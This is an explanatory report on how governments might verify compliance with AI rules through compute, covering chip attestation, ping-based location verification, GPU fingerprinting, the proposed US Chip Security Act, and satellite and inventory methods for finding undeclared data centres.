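# What a verifiable enforcement point for AI oversight would need: chips, cloud access, watermarks and model weights

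## What is an enforcement point, and what does it take to verify one?

An enforcement point, or chokepoint, is a place in the making or use of artificial intelligence (AI) that most actors must pass through, so a government can apply a rule there. The idea matters mainly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A law or treaty might cap the size of the models anyone trains, require safety tests before release, or forbid developers from sharing a dangerous model. Each of these rules needs a place where someone can check whether developers are obeying it, and where someone can act if they are not.

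Governments have so far mostly trusted what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked, and Britain's voluntary scheme. All three relied on companies' own figures for the computing power behind a model, and none had set up an independent technical way to check them.

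### The path from chip to output

Compute usually means the processing power that trains and runs AI models, or the chips that supply it. An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100, and very few firms can make one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need.

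The finished chips go into servers in data centres, whose owners either use the machines themselves or rent them out as cloud providers. A large installation is hard to overlook because it draws so much power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates the load of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced. Each server of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

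A developer trains the model in the data centre. The chips process large amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until its predictions improve. This work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the strongest models of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Lawmakers can set it as a total (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second).

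Training a model produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file avoids that cost. Running the stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief might also be able to infer the model's architecture from the weights. The developer, for its part, runs copies for customers, and the text, images and code the model produces reach the public.

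Researchers have proposed controls at four places on this path. At the chip, a hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in the processor or its firmware (built-in control software) that reports or limits where or how the chip is running. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* records expert estimates for a version that rival states could use, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

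Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers would work as they do in banking. The provider would have to establish who is renting large numbers of chips, who ultimately owns the renting company and what the work is for. For model weights, the control is weight security, the measures that stop anyone from copying or moving the file without permission. RAND points out that guarding particular copies achieves nothing once a developer has published the weights.

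The last candidate is the watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that a detector can recognise. A watermark can help show where a text or picture came from, but by itself it gives no evidence of how much compute went into the model or who holds the weights. A rule on training therefore needs a check at an earlier stage.

### Provers, verifiers and signed statements

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a state agency or a third party.

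Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate jobs. Monitoring means gathering information on how people use compute, such as billing records that show how many chip-hours a cloud customer consumed. Verification means establishing that a particular claim is true. In re-execution, for example, the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work and checks whether the result matches. Enforcement means preventing or punishing a breach, as when a cloud provider suspends a customer's account. A chip that could run only approved work would both verify and enforce, but the two are usually separate, and a verifier may well prove a violation by a government that nobody can punish.

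Verification normally starts from a declaration, in which the prover reports its data centres and what it does with them. The verifier then has to establish that the declaration is correct and that it is complete, which means looking for undeclared facilities as well as for undeclared work inside the declared ones. Baker and colleagues reason that such a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat takes the route with the lowest risk. Suppose inspectors would catch a false report nineteen times in twenty but a hidden data centre only one time in five. The cheat builds the hidden data centre, and the regime's real detection rate is one in five. (The rule of thumb ignores a prover who cheats a little on every route.)

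Much of the hoped-for evidence would come from the chips. Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the H100 at manufacture, and a start-up check called secure boot allows only firmware with a valid signature to run. The chip can then sign a report of its state, and a verifier can check the signature remotely. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter.

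Together these features allow confidential computing. Two parties agree on a program, and each can read its code beforehand. They encrypt their data so that only that program, running on particular hardware, can decrypt it. The program releases only its result, with a signature that confirms which program produced it. A verifier could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this approach with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the confidentiality would hold against every state.

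### Why most proposals start with compute

The standard argument for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues. Compute strongly affects what a model can do. The amount used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years, and developers kept paying for it because it reliably brought better models. Compute is also practical to govern. It is detectable because large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Only a handful of suppliers provide it. Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs to AI, and the finished model, lower on nearly every count, but these ratings are their judgements and are not based on measurement.

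| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data and algorithms make poor enforcement points because people can copy them very easily and nobody can recall them after publication. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Unpublished methods are not much easier to control. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found them scattered across code, documents, chat channels and researchers' heads. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models are built, could leak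 in a casual conversation at a party. Some researchers still want to restrict such work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate ways to check compliance in four groups, one of which consists of checks on declared chips.

Baker and colleagues favour compute because it is both specialised and bulky. A data centre's electricity use is also hard to hide, but everybody uses electricity, and a verifier who tried to account for all of it would have to intrude on a great deal of ordinary life.

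Sastry and colleagues think that regulating only harmful use and not development, as governments do with most products, would fail for the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so an authority could not reliably find every copy, and thieves might be running some of them. Some harms, such as those from a newly designed pathogen, also spread far beyond the place of use.

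The case for using compute as an enforcement point is weaker than it was, and its proponents admit that it will keep weakening. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer needs an eighth as much compute to reach the same performance after two years, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover. Small specialised models can also be dangerous while staying well below a threshold. Ansari gives most weight to Mueller's objection that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing. Ansari thinks large training runs could become harder to detect within a decade if developers learn to spread them over many sites. Compute is therefore the best available means of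 overseeing the largest projects, but only for a limited time.

### Five tests for a check

Whether a check would work at any of the four points depends on five questions. The first is whether it covers everyone who could break the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. One per cent of that last group is 33,600 chips, well above the 20,000 in Amazon's cluster. If one party gathered that many, it could carry out a large training run that a check on the known owners alone would miss.

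One test of an enforcement point is whether the party under inspection can forge the evidence. A company's own report is the easiest evidence to falsify. Readings from its machines are better only if the company cannot interfere with them. The H100 chip already has counters that log its operations, but they exist for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest of three designs for metering chips whose owner is hostile.

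Evidence may show the forbidden act itself or only something that tends to go with it. A long, steady, heavy power load suggests AI training, but climate models and molecular simulations produce one too, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. A rule that limits computation raises a similar doubt, because even a perfectly verified FLOP count establishes only how much computation took place, and any danger must still be inferred.

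A check has to protect legitimate secrets, because governments and companies will refuse inspections that expose their models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of a data centre may reveal something of strategic value. One remedy is to limit how much information leaves the data centre. A verdict of compliant or non-compliant is a single bit, while the weights of a large model can fill terabytes. A few kilobytes might help to settle an ambiguous case, but Baker and colleagues note that they could also leak an algorithm.

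The remaining test is whether the verifier can detect a violation in time to respond. Wasil and colleagues want warnings that come before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Suppose a forbidden training run takes three months. If the verifier checks declarations once a quarter, the run may finish and produce the weights before anyone looks. Monthly checks would leave at least two months to respond, provided the first check after the run began detected it. By Baker and colleagues' estimate, monthly checks would also cost about three times as much as quarterly ones.

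### A company, a criminal group, a state

The answers depend on who is cheating. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers may work well against an established company, which has a name, accounts and managers whom a court can summon. A well-funded criminal group can rent chips through a respectable front company. A state with its own data centres doesn't need to rent chips, so the rules don't affect it.

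Hardware shows the same gradient. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid fees or reporting duties to attack mostly through software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle stop those attacks. A criminal group in a permissive country has physical access to the chip and can buy equipment to extract its secrets or disrupt its checks, though probably not for thousands of chips. A state has specialised laboratories. Even so, altering chips one by one does not scale, and the graver danger is a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture that affects a whole production run.

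More capable adversaries require more demanding defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that a firm can protect its methods against insiders and organised cybercrime while still operating much like a normal firm. Protection against the most capable states might require isolated facilities, limits on researchers' travel and the help of a government. A state can also interfere with witnesses, for instance by keeping employees from contacting the verifier. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the opponents are well-resourced states, and treats domestic regulation as a separate and easier problem.

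No chip is likely to withstand tampering by a determined state that owns it, so Ansari proposes a lower standard. Cheating should cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance does. Hardware held by a state should be tamper-evident, meaning that tampering leaves a visible trace even if nobody can prevent it. The trace is useful only if somebody looks for it, so Baker and colleagues pair tamper-evident chips with random inspections, which the state would have to agree to.

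## Can a regulator verify where AI chips are?

Random inspections work only if the inspectors know where the chips are. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up.

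Location verification means checking where a chip is, usually from how fast it answers a signal. Its backers mostly want it for catching smugglers.

### How many chips go missing

Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers move. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and equates that with one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. That is also as many chips as in more than twenty clusters the size of Amazon's 20,000-H100 cluster.

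The New York Times found a market vendor arranging a chip shipment to Shenzhen worth over $100 million, according to AI Frontiers. Bloomberg uncovered a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

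Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US officials had secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker only helps if officials already suspect a shipment, and it only works until the buyer unpacks the shipment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so the agency can't investigate every buyer. These limits explain the interest in using the chip itself to verify its location.

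### What the delay of a signal proves

The leading proposal is ping-based location verification. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends a fresh random number to a chip that holds a secret key. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the right key produced it, and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the landmark and the chip.

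Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Light in a vacuum travels about 50% faster, so a verifier who wanted to allow for links faster than ordinary fibre would set the limit at 1,500 kilometres. The true distance is normally shorter than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If several landmarks ping the same chip, each reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

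This method is much less precise than satellite navigation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, accepted that tradeoff in its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* because the delay is much harder to fake than a GPS reading. IAPS judged the method precise enough for export controls, where the regulator mainly needs to know which country a chip is in.

The owner of a chip can delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster to make it look nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the key is close to the landmark, while a slow reply gives very little information about where the key is.

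If a chip sold to a data centre in Singapore answers a landmark there within 10 milliseconds, it isn't in any Chinese city. If it takes 40 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, including Shenzhen. Smugglers may have moved it to China, or it may still be in Singapore on a busy network. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post, attributes such false alarms to congestion, which changes from moment to moment although the distance formula treats it as fixed. The post suggests measuring the network's delay at the time of each query, which would reduce false alarms but leave the remaining slow replies ambiguous.

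Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China by itself only if the whole exchange, including the time the chip took to sign, lasted less than about 1.4 milliseconds. In a border region, the regulator would often have to send someone to inspect the chips in person.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public evaluation is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. Its researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judged methods of locating chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that ping-based checks and physical inspections are the most feasible.

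| Method | CSET's judgement |
|---|---|
| Ping-based location verification | Among the two most feasible; cheaper than inspections for what it delivers, and scales better as the number of chips grows |
| Physical inspections | Among the two most feasible; best used to follow up leads from pings |
| Other geolocation mechanisms | Less robust than pings |
| Inventory management tools | Less robust than pings |
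| Mail-in inspections | Less robust than pings |
| Video inspections | Less robust than pings |

CSET expects a ping-based system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but not to establish the location of every chip. Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 200, and in a given month 1% of the other chips respond too slowly for innocent reasons. The regulator gets about 1,200 leads, and only one in six is genuine. Inspectors could clear many of them together, since AI chips sit in servers of eight and data centres hold thousands, but they would still have to visit the sites.

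On cost, CSET calls location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Two years earlier, IAPS sounded more optimistic, estimating that a delay-based system that ran purely in software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is at most $10 each, for processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars. But the two assessments cover different systems. IAPS priced the software and treated a central chip registry as an addition, while CSET has in mind a system with a certified operator, inspectors, and an organisation that keeps track of where every chip is supposed to be.

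CSET researchers also warn that location verification has significant shortcomings, which limit its effectiveness and net value and have received too little attention. Much of their advice concerns who should run the system. A chip may pass from a distributor to a cloud company and then to a second buyer. If each owner had to report a missing chip, the duty would eventually fall on the person who diverted it. The researchers therefore recommend making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, however often it changes hands. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

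CSET would have a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer that finds its own products in the wrong country may lose a customer. Under CSET's proposal, each responsible company would initially choose its own technique. After a period of testing, BIS could mandate whichever worked best or keep the choice open.

Whoever operates the system, a ping reaches only chips that are registered and connected to a network, so it cannot find unregistered ones. It also doesn't show what a chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be serving a US company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The same article argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale,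 because chips sit inside servers in layered and often opaque installations. That objection has more force against continuous tracking than against an occasional ping, which doesn't require knowing where in a building the chip is.

### Identifying a chip without its key

A ping measures the distance to whatever holds the key. If an owner extracted a chip's key, a decoy could use it to answer the challenges from the approved address while the real chip went abroad. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features, which supply the keys, to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. This concern applies more to states and very well-funded groups than to market vendors.

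Tee and Happel instead propose identifying a chip by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs (graphics processing units, which most AI chips are), even those of the same model. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to update a shared counter. It records the order in which they reach the counter, which differs from chip to chip and so serves as a fingerprint.

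The program starts from a random number, called a seed, and each seed gives a different fingerprint. If a chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could store it and send it again. Before a chip is sold, the verifier runs the program on it with many seeds and stores the results. Later, a trusted server picks a seed it has not used before, asks for the fingerprint, and checks that it matches the stored result and came back in time.

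Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 Nvidia H200s, the successor to the H100, which they rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each chip, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and the other two as the later check. They could identify the right chip from a single run 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose lower end was 98.5 per cent. Another test with 8 chips and 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

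The results are good for a first attempt, but the sample is small. The paired result does not rule out an accuracy of 98.5 per cent, which would mean 1,500 wrong identifications in a fleet of 100,000. Telling 100,000 chips apart is also harder than telling 24 apart. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more fingerprints per chip, which could make registration slow. If a regulator wanted one check a day for five years, with a new seed each time and eight registered runs per seed as in the test, each chip would need nearly 12 hours of registration before its sale.

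Timing is a bigger problem. One run of the program takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier must subtract from the total delay to find the distance. A distance of 1,000 kilometres adds 10 milliseconds, about a third of one per cent of the running time. If an owner made the program run just one per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise this risk, and they did not test the location step. So far, their method is much better at establishing which chip answered than where it is.

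They also leave open whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use, and whether an attacker could simulate a chip quickly enough to answer in its place. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who had beaten every known one would still risk failing the next challenge.

### The Chip Security Act

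The main attempt to require location verification by law is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories and would have required them to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

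The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill's central provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require that every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred abroad have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether it has been illegally diverted. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the techniques must be feasible on the day the Act becomes law, a condition that fingerprinting would hardly meet yet.

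The Act would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, so it does not require pings. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and one option is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists the routes as facility inspections, company assurances and ping-based signals. This flexibility fits CSET's advice to experiment first, but the department could also satisfy the Act with company assurances, which are the easiest evidence to falsify.

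Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive unannounced or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter ones. If smuggling continued at the average rate in the 2024–25 estimate, another 225,000 chips would reach China during the year the Commerce Department is given to act.

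Whether a year is enough is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. He said this in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, as retold by Newsroom America. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm his account, so it rests on the recollection of a politician with an interest in the bill.

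Independent researchers agree more with Foster than with the industry association, at least on the simpler checks. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists mechanisms for policymakers that could be in place within about a year. CSET also considers pings feasible. The association has a stronger case when it calls location verification "untested", because nobody has published a trial of it on a large fleet whose owners were trying to cheat.

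### Nvidia's software and the backdoor dispute

Nvidia has since weakened the claim that verifying chip locations is infeasible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software checks whether chips are at authorised sites using the servers' own readings and communication delay, which is what a ping measures.

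On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also promised to keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that the tool is free and that the new policy matters most to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where new US limits on remote access to chips also apply.

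Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The requirement should raise that share. The tool also falls short of CSET's design, which calls for an independent operator, because the customer runs it and the chip seller supplies it. It gives customers who intend to comply a convenient way to prove their compliance, but a smuggler would presumably avoid buying as a registered neocloud.

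The other objection to location checks is that they might let an outsider interfere with the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its products contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

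Supporters of the Act reply that a ping needs none of these things. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, cites a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Action Fund says the Act forbids such features, but the clause it quotes only keeps the Act from requiring them, so a company may still be free to build them.

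The technical risk is smaller than that of a kill switch, but it is real, because any function that answers strangers over a network gives attackers something to probe. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) is subtitled "Building an Attack Surface". An attack surface is all the points where an intruder might get in. Buyers in China, or in any country that distrusts Washington, will care less about assurances of the function's purpose than about the chance to examine it, which an American law cannot provide by itself.

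### The Act and the defence bill

Congress has been negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. The R Street Institute complains that this route inhibits debate. When lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put the Act and two other chip measures into the bill, Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

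In early November the three measures were still candidates for "possible inclusion", according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the measures.

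The Act was therefore on course to be included in the final bill, but it was not yet law. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the compromise text, which Bloomberg expected within days. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page had only the House's own bill, H.R. 8800, and the committee's drafts. In a statement on 30 November, Nvidia also spoke of working with Congress on limits that lawmakers had not yet set. The one-year deadline and the list of permitted mechanisms come from the March version, and negotiators may have changed both.

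## Can undeclared data centres be found?

Pings and fingerprints, like every other check on compute, work only on registered chips. Suppose a country owns a million AI chips and inspectors watch 95% of them perfectly. The remaining 50,000 could carry out a forbidden training run, and nothing on the monitored chips would reveal it. A rule on compute therefore depends on finding undeclared data centres, or on accounting for chips so well that few could end up in one.

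### Three tasks, and where each one fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every newly made chip into a monitored facility, and finding the chips that already exist elsewhere. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that the proposals focused most on chips already under control. Two of the eight had no measure for finding hidden chips.

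They then asked what happens to each task as the forbidden amount of compute shrinks and fits into a smaller building. They define a measure's "enforcement breaking point" as the point at which it stops working.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips becomes unreliable first as the threshold is lowered. The search depends mostly on what can be observed from outside, and a smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building. Monitoring works chip by chip, so a lower threshold makes it more expensive but not less reliable. New chips are tracked from the factory, whatever the size of the cluster they end up in. Secret chip factories might become possible at low thresholds, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

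The table shows how they describe three sizes of facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, a common unit for adding up the power of different chips.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
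| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

### What satellites can show

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Amazon's 20,000-H100 cluster would be well above that limit. Cooling is the main clue, because a row of cooling towers stands out beside a small building. A 10 MW site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

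The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier for satellite images. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, and the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

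Some large sites are also hard to recognise. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Analysts can still look for backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI also expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

The 10 MW limit is also a limit on power, and the amount of computing it allows depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre with 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 4,800 per 10 MW. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site by compute, has 1.1 million on 946 MW, or nearly 12,000 per 10 MW. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. If a whole site like Colossus 2 improved that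 much, more than 60,000 H100-equivalents would fit under the 10 MW limit.

Some proposed rules would apply to far smaller facilities. One of the eight proposals, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would monitor any facility with more than 16 H100s, whereas satellites can reliably reveal only sites about 600 times that size or larger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out one large training run, so even fairly small data centres may need monitoring.

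All these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think those at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

### How much of the world's compute has been located

Epoch AI estimates that its public database of data centres covered 46% of global AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes, and now covers 96 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that the sites Epoch AI had located held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but that share is out of date.

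The other 54% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States. It acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. But the 46% gives little idea of how well a search would work if a data centre's owner wanted to hide it. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and other public sources before it studies the satellite images. At Horinger, it followed construction from land clearing in October 2023 to the first working building in June 2025, but the project had begun with an official ceremony.

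Coverage of China is especially uncertain. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch AI's figures for China as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Epoch AI can name an owner for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78%), more than it can locate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate total sales and divide them among buyers, and does not track individual chips. The results don't show where the chips are, and the estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips.

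The 20.2 million also appears to measure computing power rather than the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. That total is quickly going out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole stock in Koopmanschap and Barten's calculation.

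### Reconciling production with declarations

A verifier with access to factory records could add up all the chips ever produced, subtract those in declared data centres and those that owners have scrapped, and look for the remainder.

Small errors in the chip inventory can hide many data centres. In an inventory of 20 million chips, a 1% gap is 200,000 chips, enough to fill 20 sites of 10,000 chips each. Sites of that size are near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. To rule out even one of them from the records alone, the verifier would need an inventory accurate to 0.05%. If the stock doubled, a 1% gap would fill 40 sites.

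Public records are much less accurate than that. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named major owner, but that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips could also be spread across 100 sites of 10,000 each.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, shows how hard it is to interpret a gap between the chips a company imports and those found at its sites. According to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. These figures don't show where the other 50,000 or so, more than a third of the total, went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted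 none to China.

The declared stock may also be fake. US prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Inspectors therefore have to count the machines and check that they are genuine.

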